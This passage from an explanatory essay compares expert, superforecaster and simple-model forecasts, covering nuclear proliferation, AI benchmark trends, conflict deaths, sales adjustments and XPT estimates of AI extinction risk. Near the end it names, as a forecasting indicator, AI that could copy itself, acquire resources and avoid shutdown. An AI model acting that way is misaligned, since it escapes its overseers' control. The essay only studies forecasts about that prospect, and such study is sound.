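| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' figures fit a constant risk quite well. The generalists started much higher but ended at almost the same place, so they either expected the danger to fall or did not add it up properly. (Applying the formula to a group's average somewhat overstates what its members' separate forecasts imply, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 75% against 42%.)

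Nuclear deterrence is the idea that fear of retaliation prevents attack. People who thought it was fragile also gave higher probabilities of war at every horizon, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.77.

No nuclear war happened by 2022, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if one had. These are averages over the 10-year and 25-year forecasts:

| Outcome | Experts' Brier score | Generalists' Brier score | Experts' log score | Generalists' log score |
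|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war by 2022 (actual) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |

If a single nuclear war had occurred, the forecasters who now look best would have looked worst. The absence of one is also very weak evidence that they were right. The experts' average forecast gave an 89% chance of no nuclear war in 25 years and the generalists' gave 82%, so this outcome was only about 1.09 times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the generalists'. The researchers add that nobody knows whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there would be a 28% chance of no nuclear war in 25 years.

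Newer surveys show that opinion still differs widely. For Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the US public. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a more extreme case from March 2022, when eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear strike on London in the next month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

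### How much can three countries prove?

The proliferation result is statistically significant, but the test treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as independent. Only ten of them had a positive outcome, and those ten came from three countries. Five were Pakistan's 1998 tests, counted once for each forecast that covered them. Pakistan tested just after India did, so there may have been fewer than three independent events. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that forecasts about these three countries account for slightly more than half of the experts' advantage over generalists.

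Another problem was the scale's steps of 10 percentage points, which some participants complained were too coarse for unlikely events. Someone who believed a risk was 4% and someone who believed it was 0.04% both had to answer 0.

Tetlock and colleagues found an alternative outcome at least moderately plausible only for Iran. If they count Iran as a nuclear power, the experts' advantage rises slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If they also count Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as having followed Iran, it falls to 0.36. Iran's nuclear status remains unsettled. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian members of parliament were discussing in November whether to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

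Tetlock and colleagues describe two ways to read their results. Radical sceptics believe that long-range political forecasting is futile because tiny events can change the course of history. They argue that the experts were lucky in one subject during one calm period, and that the researchers made success likely by choosing slow-changing variables. Moderate meliorists believe that some things are predictable and that knowledge and training can improve forecasts. They reply that chance alone does not explain how the experts gave high probabilities to the right countries. The experts still beat generalists when the researchers kept only the hard cases, whether those were just the three countries that went nuclear or those three plus Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya.

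The researchers wanted both sides to state their expectations before the next study. They imagine a sceptic who expects experts to have an advantage of 0 beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, and a meliorist who expects 0.20, give or take 0.15. If those beliefs follow bell curves and a study measured the advantage perfectly, a result of 0.40 would favour the meliorist by about 800 to 1. But a study with few independent outcomes measures the advantage imprecisely. If its result could easily be off by 0.25, the same result would favour the meliorist by only about 2 to 1. The proliferation result should therefore make a sceptic less certain, but it is too weak to settle the argument.

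The researchers fitted a curve to the experts' accuracy scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it to longer ranges. On this curve, proliferation experts forecasting a century ahead would still do better than someone who always answers 50%, while forecasts about borders would fall to that level just after 50 years. These projections extrapolate from only three points. Always answering 50% is also a poor benchmark, because forecasting no change beats it whenever fewer than a quarter of cases change.

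Poast doubts that plain probabilities are the right thing to score. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability and war, but only if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, so the prediction didn't fail, but a scoring rule that ignored the condition would count it as wrong.

The experts forecast yes-or-no events: whether countries would declare nuclear weapons and whether borders would move. Because none of these outcomes grew exponentially, the experts' success doesn't show whether specialists could beat extrapolation of an exponential trend over 25 years.

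### Older forecasts of technology

Old technology forecasts cover fast-growing quantities, but few allow a fair test. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser searched for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found he could learn little from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. For instance, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 did not define "reliable". Others were precise, but nobody had kept the figures needed to check them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a bold guess and a near-certainty counted the same. Forecasters also had little reason to be accurate, because even the organisers of the best-known exercises apparently never went back to check. Most importantly for this question, almost no study compared the forecasts with a simple rule. Muehlhauser commissioned a new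 study to do better, but it had some of the same problems. In 2023 he added a note pointing readers to Tetlock and colleagues' 25-year results.

One of the retrospectives he found, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), shows how these problems affect the results. It covers 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020, taken from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how far each forecast had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, and those about physical technology, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

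Kott and Perconti had no simple rule to compare this result with. They removed qualifications such as "if research succeeds" from the forecasts and did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed. They counted a technology as available if a working system existed anywhere in the developed world, even as an experiment. The list also included contradictory forecasts, such as that electromagnetic guns would be available and that they would not, so some were bound to come true.

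Fye and colleagues found that only 14% of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead were successful, compared with 38% to 39% of those made over shorter horizons. Much of the difference from Kott and Perconti's 0.76 could come from the scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. If someone in 1995 predicted a device for 2020 and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct, but Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong because it was off by 15 years and the limit was 7.5.

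Kott and Perconti also describe a 1981 exercise in which forecasters predicted whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would happen by 2011. The forecasters got 13 right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

An older set of forecasts was also more accurate about information technology than about other fields. Albright reviewed predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000 and judged about 80% of those on computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of the rest. Albright attributes the difference to computing's steady trends of rising performance and falling cost, which were already established in 1967. If so, the forecasters did best where they had a trend to follow, and simply extending that trend might have worked just as well.

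## When does extrapolation fail, and what can judgement add?

Extending a trend, as the 1967 forecasts about computing may have done, works as long as the cause of the trend stays the same. It fails when that cause changes, when growth reaches a ceiling, or when the forecaster extends the wrong figures.

People can know things that past figures don't show, so in principle they can foresee some of these failures. In practice, social scientists have rarely beaten simple models of social trends, and most models of armed conflict have been less accurate than a forecast of no change. Company forecasters have done somewhat better by adjusting statistical forecasts, mainly when the adjustments were large or downward.

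### Growth with a ceiling

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every period, so after t periods it is 2^t. If growth slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling of 100, it may follow a logistic curve:

value after t periods = 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−t))

For a ceiling of 1,000, replace 100 with 1,000 and 99 with 999.

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
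| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three periods the highest and lowest values are only about 7% apart, less than the error in many real measurements. After ten periods the highest is 11 times the lowest. On a curve like this, a quantity that has reached a given percentage of its ceiling is roughly that percentage below pure doubling. So if the figures are accurate only to within 10%, nobody could detect the ceiling from them until the quantity had reached at least a tenth of it.

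Before growth slows, a forecaster has to know something about its cause to estimate the ceiling. A virus can't infect more people than live in a town, and a benchmark score can't exceed 100%. Even a rough estimate of the ceiling helps with timing. If a quantity starts at 1, initially doubles every period and follows a logistic curve, it reaches half of a ceiling of 100 after 6.6 periods and half of a ceiling of 1,000 after 10. A tenfold mistake about the ceiling therefore changes the date of the halfway point by only 3.3 periods, though the forecast of the final level would still be wrong by a factor of ten.

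Knowing that growth has a ceiling is not a reason to expect it to slow soon, but the XPT's participants may have treated it as one when they forecast AI spending.

### The faster AI trend after 2024

Growth can also speed up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single measure. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports that growth in METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete sped up by 40% in October 2024.

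In early 2025, forecasters had less than a year of figures from the faster period. Extending the older rate for two years would have added 16 points to the index, while extending the newer one would have added 30. The difference is larger when growth is exponential. Something that doubles every seven months grows 11-fold in two years. If it speeds up by 40%, it doubles every five months and grows 28-fold over the same period.

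Todd could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between it and the slower one. In August 2025, for example, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025. The faster trend continued, and he gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would accelerate further.

Forecasting halfway between the two trends was a reasonable hedge. If either trend had continued exactly, the halfway forecast for the index would have been off by 7 points, whereas choosing the wrong trend would have meant an error of 14. But the resulting central forecast matched neither trend. A forecaster who thought the two trends equally likely could have given probabilities for both instead.

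Knowing the cause of the acceleration might have helped. Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Someone who expected companies to keep improving these methods had a reason to extend the faster trend. However, the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the index began rising faster. A new method can also produce a single jump without further acceleration.

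Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and two separate straight lines performed best on those three. A test like this can identify a change in the trend only once there is enough data from after the change.

### Choosing the figures to extend

A forecaster extrapolating a trend has to decide how far back the data should go. A short series gives a noisy estimate of the trend, while a long one may include years when conditions were different. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied four British-based companies and found that forecasters relied too heavily on recent data. Forecasters at one company never used sales figures more than three years old because "back then the trends were different". Some forecasts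 used only the last six months, which is too short to show a seasonal pattern. Fildes and Goodwin saw no evidence that anyone had tested whether discarding the older data helped.

Fildes and Goodwin advise using all the data unless there is a good reason not to. For AI in early 2025, following that advice would have produced forecasts that were too low. A better approach is to check which period of past data, such as the last two years or the last ten, has usually predicted the following year more accurately. But this test would not have settled which period to use for AI, because the trend had changed too recently.

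The choice of scale matters as well. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that, with steady progress on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a benchmark score has just risen from 10% to 20% in a year. There are at least three ways to continue the trend:

| Method | Next year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 points | 30% | 40% | 50% |
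| Double the score | 40% | 80% | 160% |
| Multiply the odds by 2.25 | 36% | 56% | 74% |

The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. They rose from 10/90 to 20/80, a factor of 2.25. Extending that growth produces a logistic curve that never exceeds 100%, so this is the only one of the three methods that can't give an impossible score. All three fit the two known figures perfectly.

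A forecaster can also choose the wrong series, such as the total cost of wind power instead of its separate parts.

### Social scientists against simple models

In 2020 the pandemic disrupted many social trends at once. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments in which teams of researchers forecast how American society would change during the pandemic's first year. The teams forecast up to 12 monthly measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the two main parties, and racial and gender bias. The organisers gave them data going back to January 2017.

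The three simple models were the historical average, a random walk, and a straight line fitted to a randomly chosen stretch of past data.

| | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Forecasts | 359 | 546 |
| Months covered | May 2020 to April 2021 | November 2020 to April 2021 |
| Scientists beat all three models | 1 measure of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Scientists beat the models' average | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

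The scientists' only clear win in the first tournament was on a measure of how strongly people say they associate careers with men rather than women. In the second, all five of their wins were on measures of racial or gender bias. On political polarisation, their error was about twice that of the straight line.

Beating all three models on the same measure is a hard test, because nobody knew in advance which model would do best. But the organisers also gave the data for the first tournament to 802 members of the American public, and the scientists were more accurate than them on only four of the 12 measures.

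Forecasts usually get less accurate the further ahead they look, but a sudden change can reverse this. In the first tournament, the scientists' errors were larger for the first six months than for the next six. Many had started from the last figures before the pandemic. Several measures then moved sharply and later began to return to normal, so the later months were closer to those figures.

Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average error of forecasts for November to April fell by about a fifth once they had seen data from the pandemic's first months. But teams that revised their earlier forecasts did no better than teams that entered only the second tournament.

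The more accurate teams used past data. About half the teams relied only on theory or intuition, and in the first tournament their forecasts were not significantly better than the public's. Simple statistical models did better than complicated ones. Teams also tended to do better if a member had published research on the subject or had competed in a forecasting tournament before. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Together, however, the measured features of teams and their methods explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

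Every team knew about the pandemic, but those that included its expected course in their forecasts were not significantly more accurate. A forecaster can know that the cause of a trend has changed without knowing how much the change will affect the figures, or even whether it will raise or lower them.

### Forecasting armed conflict

In most countries, most months pass without any deaths from war, so a forecast of no change is hard to beat. VIEWS, a research project that produces early warnings of violence, has run two competitions to see whether models can do better. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) describes the first, in which 15 teams forecast changes in the number of deaths from conflicts involving a government.

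Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that most of the models lost to the no-change forecast on common measures of accuracy. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful places. But where the level of violence changed, almost all of the models beat the organisers' own statistical benchmark, and they predicted increases better than decreases.

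The scoring method partly explains why the no-change forecast did so well. Suppose a country has a 99% chance of no deaths next month and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average outcome is 10 deaths. A forecast of 10 is the more useful warning, but its expected absolute error is 19.8 deaths, compared with 10 for a forecast of 0.

The second competition therefore asked 13 teams for probabilities of different death tolls between July 2024 and June 2025. Its main score extends the ordinary error to a whole set of probabilities and rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. Lower scores are better. In the example above, a forecaster who gave exactly the right probabilities would now beat someone who always said 0, but only by 1%, with an expected score of 9.9 against 10.

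The organisers also added a stronger simple rule called Conflictology. It treats a country's death tolls from each of the last 12 months as equally likely in a future month. If nobody died in ten of those months, 20 people died in one and 100 died in the other, it gives an 83% chance of no deaths and about an 8% chance each of 20 and 100 deaths. The rule can allow for renewed fighting after a quiet month, but it can't predict a war in a country that has had a year of peace.

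In February 2025, more than halfway through the forecast period, Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and smaller areas, according to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the competition.

One of its closest rivals on smaller areas came from Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*. Their models first estimate the chance that anyone will die in a given area, then the likely number of deaths if anyone does. In tests on 2018 to 2023, the models nearly always beat rules based on past conflict, though by small margins. Their advantage was clearest in countries and years with some violence, while the simple rules ranked higher in peaceful countries.

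That result does not separate new wars from continuing ones. Mittermaier and colleagues say that forecasting systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will start. The most informative detailed data available are often records of past violence, which help least in places that have had none.

### Prediction markets against simple models

Prediction markets combine many people's judgements, so they give some idea of how much judgement can add to a good simple model. A 2010 study, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top*, found that the markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on films' box-office takings.

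The post argues that these gains are larger than they look. For sports, the simplest model used only which team was playing at home. Adding both teams' records improved the result by 0.8 percentage points, and the market improved it by another 0.4, half as much as the records did. Leagues also use salary caps and other rules to keep teams evenly matched, which makes games hard to predict.

Skill seems to improve forecasts of world events more than forecasts of sports. The sports markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than always answering 50%, while the best forecasters on Metaculus were 0.13 better. But always answering 50% is as poor a benchmark here as it was for nuclear proliferation, so the 0.13 does not measure how much judgement adds to a sensible simple rule.

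### Adjusting a statistical forecast

A practical compromise is to start from the trend and adjust it only for a specific cause that the past figures don't reflect. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of an online forecasting textbook, gives similar advice and warns against adjusting for a pattern the model seems to have missed, because people tend to see patterns in random variation.

Companies are a good place to test this because their software predicts sales of thousands of products, managers change some of the predictions, and the companies soon learn what sold. A manager might raise a forecast because of a planned promotion, or lower it after hearing that a customer would order less. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) analysed the forecasts of three manufacturers and a retailer, the same four companies as in Fildes and Goodwin's article.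 The table shows the median error as a percentage of actual sales.

| Forecasts that managers changed | No-change forecast | Software | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 25.8% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 25.2% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 20.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 14.7% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The manufacturers' upward and downward adjustments both improved the typical forecast. At the retailer, a forecast of no change was more accurate than either the software's forecasts or the managers'. The retailer's upward adjustments look worse than they were, because its managers were often estimating how much stock would cover unusually high demand rather than the most likely level of sales.

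The damage from adjustment looks larger in average errors than in median errors. When the manufacturers raised a forecast, the average error grew from 29.1% to 39.6%, so some of the increases must have been far too large. When they lowered one, the average error fell from 46.9% to 26.6%. Overall, adjustment reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, and it would have reduced it by about 9 points if managers had made only the downward changes. However, this measure penalises excessive increases more than excessive cuts, because a forecast can be more than 100% too high but never more than 100% too low.

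Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism. When the manufacturers adjusted the software's forecast upward, sales turned out below the original forecast more than a third of the time. Colleagues in sales and marketing may have encouraged the managers to expect too much from promotions.

Larger adjustments were more reliable. When the manufacturers raised a forecast by more than the typical amount, they had the direction right 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. For reductions, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that managers made large changes only when they had good information, since a large mistake could get them into trouble. Managers seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings changed more of the early forecasts, then got tired and accepted the later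 ones.

A larger analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found less favourable results. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Large reductions again tended to help, and increases were again more likely to reduce accuracy. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed to react instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias made them more accurate.

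People may find it hard to leave a forecast alone. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which participants kept making adjustments even though a screen showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Other experiments found that adjusting for a specific event, such as a promotion, probably helps if the information is reliable and random variation does not hide the event's effect.

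The company studies support adjusting forecasts only for a named cause, but they did not test this directly. The 2006 analysis used the size of an adjustment as a stand-in for the quality of the information behind it. In a separate survey, 69% of companies said they recorded their reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies in the study did so effectively. The study's forecasts were also made only one week or one month ahead, when managers often knew about a coming promotion.

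Over longer horizons, forecasters have to judge causes that are much less certain. Some have done this well, including the COVID-19 forecasters in Germany and Poland, who allowed for a new lockdown, and wind specialists, who expected offshore costs to start falling. Anyone who expects a trend to slow abruptly, as the LEAP panel did for the length of tasks AI can complete, should be able to say what would cause the slowdown, such as a shortage of chips or money, and roughly when it would start.

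## Can a good record show whose estimate of catastrophe to trust?

Company managers learn within weeks whether an adjustment improved their sales forecast, but people who estimate the chance of human extinction never get such feedback. Anyone deciding whose estimate to believe therefore has to look at how the forecasters did on other questions.

Short-run forecasting records were almost no help in the XPT. Superforecasters gave much lower estimates of catastrophe than domain experts did, but participants with better short-run scores did not give clearly higher or lower estimates. Researchers have also tried to identify early warning signs and to score people on how well they predict each other's forecasts. Neither method has settled the disagreement.

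### The estimates for 2100

The XPT's organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median estimates.

| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
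| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The Forecasting Research Institute says the gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was widest on AI. But as a ratio, they disagreed almost as much about extinction from nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear threats. Knowing a lot about AI can't by itself explain a high estimate for nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may come from a general view of how fragile the world is. The dangers may also be connected, for example if AI makes biological weapons easier to build.

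Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others.

The figures may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. When they asked members of the public for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute, commenting on its launch post, expected a smaller effect among the XPT's participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect could still matter. If asking for odds cut superforecasters' estimates only a thousandfold, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000.

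Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. Both groups' estimates could be too high or too low.

### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, then compared the groups' estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided "limited evidence" about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

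This result makes a strong link between forecasting skill and beliefs about risk unlikely, but a weak one could have gone undetected. If three-quarters of the variation in short-run scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as only about 0.1. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant.

Which group has the better record also depends on which questions are counted. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but experts did better on AI, so someone who thinks only the AI questions are relevant to AI risk will trust the experts more.

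### Why waiting will not settle it

If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%. The evidence will then favour the superforecasters by a factor of

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

If someone had started out thinking the two estimates were equally likely to be right, almost eighty years of waiting would have raised their confidence in the superforecasters' estimate only from 50% to 50.7%.

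| Question | Factor favouring superforecasters if it does not happen | Factor favouring experts if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 1.03 | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 1.14 | 2.2 |

Extinction would be stronger evidence and would favour the experts, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Anyone who checks in 2100 will therefore find that extinction has not happened, however high the risk was. A catastrophe short of extinction would leave survivors to score the forecasts, but it would favour the experts by only about two to one.

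Forecasters usually build a record by answering many questions. If a hundred independent dangers each had two estimates, 3% and 0.38%, and none of them happened, the evidence would favour the lower estimate by about 14 to 1. But whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is only one question.

### No past cases to extend

Simple extrapolation does no better here. An event that has never happened has no trend to extend, and the no-change forecast gives it a probability of zero. That forecast will score perfectly every year until the event happens.

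An event that has never happened can still have a probability above zero. A factory that opened last week has never had a fire, but an insurer would still charge to cover it. One traditional way to estimate such a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has not happened in n periods, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) in the next one.

Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, so the rule gives them about a 0.03% chance of dying out in the next century. But for nearly all that time there were no computers, so those centuries are weak evidence about AI. If only the last century counts, n is 1 and the rule gives 33%. Both groups' estimates for AI and for extinction from any cause lie between these two figures. The rule's answer depends almost entirely on which centuries the forecaster treats as similar to the next one.

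Trends in AI capabilities can help forecasters estimate when AI will become more capable than people, but they can't show how likely such systems are to kill everyone, because there are no past cases.

### The case for superforecasters

Superforecasters have given accurate probabilities on hundreds of questions, which few experts have tried to do. They usually start from base rates, which partly protects them from alarming stories. This is useful because specialists have often exaggerated danger. For instance, most of the nuclear predictions Yusuf reviewed were too pessimistic.

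However, superforecasters' record mostly covers events less than two years away, with probabilities well above 1%. A forecaster can be well calibrated at 30% without being able to tell a 0.4% risk from a 4% one. Starting from the past also works badly for judging whether something unprecedented will happen. This habit may partly explain why superforecasters expected so little of AI in the XPT.

A commenter on the XPT's launch post pointed out that Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety both did especially well in Scott Alexander's 2023 forecasting contest and both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter acknowledged that these were only a few cases and that people in the same community may share opinions.

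### A million collective forecasts

The largest test of calibration so far appeared in October 2026 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. A team led by Michael Gilead, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, studied 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. The forecasts covered twelve subjects and ten years, and were made between a few hours and several years ahead.

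According to the published abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. An earlier version, *The knowability of the future*, reports that this calibration appeared early, while information was still scarce. The NEWSru.co.il news article *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that it was already visible after the first quarter of a contract's life. Forecasts became more accurate after that mainly because participants got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

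But the forecasts were biased in some of the most important areas. NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it for events involving elections.

Good overall calibration can hide errors on particular subjects. Suppose a platform gives a 10% chance to each of 1,000 conflicts and 1,000 election outcomes. If 70 conflicts and 130 election outcomes happen, that is exactly 10% of the 2,000 events. The platform looks perfectly calibrated overall, even though its forecasts were too high for conflicts and too low for election outcomes.

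War and technology are two of the main subjects in debates about catastrophe, so this bias gives weak support to people who think the XPT's estimates are too high. The study pooled many kinds of event within each subject, and the bias may not hold for each kind. For example, XPT participants and LEAP experts underestimated AI's benchmark scores, even though the platforms overestimated technological events in general. A bias measured on questions that resolve within a few years may also not apply to an unprecedented event decades away.

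### The case for experts

Understanding the causes should matter more when there are no past cases to count. An AI researcher may know why a training method could give a system dangerous goals, and a biologist may know which steps in making a weapon are hard. In Tetlock's study, proliferation experts beat generalists over 25 years. The XPT's AI experts also made smaller errors than superforecasters on AI benchmarks.

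Those smaller errors are some evidence that AI experts understand how fast AI is advancing. To estimate the risk of extinction, they also have to judge what AI systems would try to do, how governments would respond and whether anything could kill people in the most remote places. AI researchers have no record of success on those questions. They may also have been more accurate on the benchmarks because experts generally tend to expect more change. The XPT's climate-technology experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were further off.

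A survey after the XPT gives some idea of how much the speed of AI progress matters. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or that changes the economy just as much.

| AI extinction by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 2% | 0.225% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% |

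(The original estimates differ from the earlier table because only some participants answered the survey.)

Superforecasters who turn out to be wrong about the speed of AI should therefore raise their estimates more than fourfold. Their estimates would still be far below those of the experts, who would also raise theirs. So the experts' more accurate benchmark forecasts are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' exact figure, but they don't show that the experts' figure is right.

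In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

### Who becomes a risk expert?

People who already fear a technology have more reason to make a career of studying its dangers. Suppose 1,000 scientists have the same information. Nine hundred put the risk of some disaster at 0.5%, and the other hundred put it at 10%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second go into risk research, the field will have 9 members who say 0.5% and 20 who say 10%. Its median estimate will be 10%, although the median among all the scientists is 0.5%.

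A large share of the XPT's experts belonged to the effective altruism movement, which fits this explanation. But people may also join the movement or the field because they studied the evidence and found it worrying. Surveying people before they begin studying the subject and again some years later would help separate the two explanations.

The experts' high dropout rate may have been another form of selection. One commenter suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including arguments that AI could soon kill everyone. The commenter proposed giving participants a personality test and recruiting academics who do not study such risks as a comparison group.

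Superforecasters are also a selected group, chosen for their accuracy on short-range questions. If people who expect little change tend to do well on those questions, the group will contain many of them, whether or not that expectation suits a forecast for 2100.

### Looking for early signs

If an event by 2030 could show which side was right about 2100, forecasters wouldn't have to wait until the end of the century to find out. Before the XPT, Karger and colleagues had proposed using groups of such indicators. Each should be strongly related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to the others, so that it adds new information.

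*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI and asked them to find the best indicators. The eleven "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were all domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the participants' estimates don't represent superforecasters or AI experts in general.

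Participants spent eight weeks reading background material, debating online and holding video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median estimate | Concerned | Skeptics |
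|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| At the end | 20% | 0.12% |

Even this small change was partly due to events outside the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said the reason was that policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so a lack of understanding does not seem to explain why the others held firm.

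One of the best indicators Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculate that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

To see why the figure is so low, take the skeptics' own numbers. In the interview with Rodriguez, Karger says that they gave this finding about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. A consistent person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. So if the finding does not happen, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09%, because

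0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091% ≈ 0.1%

The skeptics therefore expect to learn very little from the question. A positive answer would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, but it would still be far below the concerned group's 20%.

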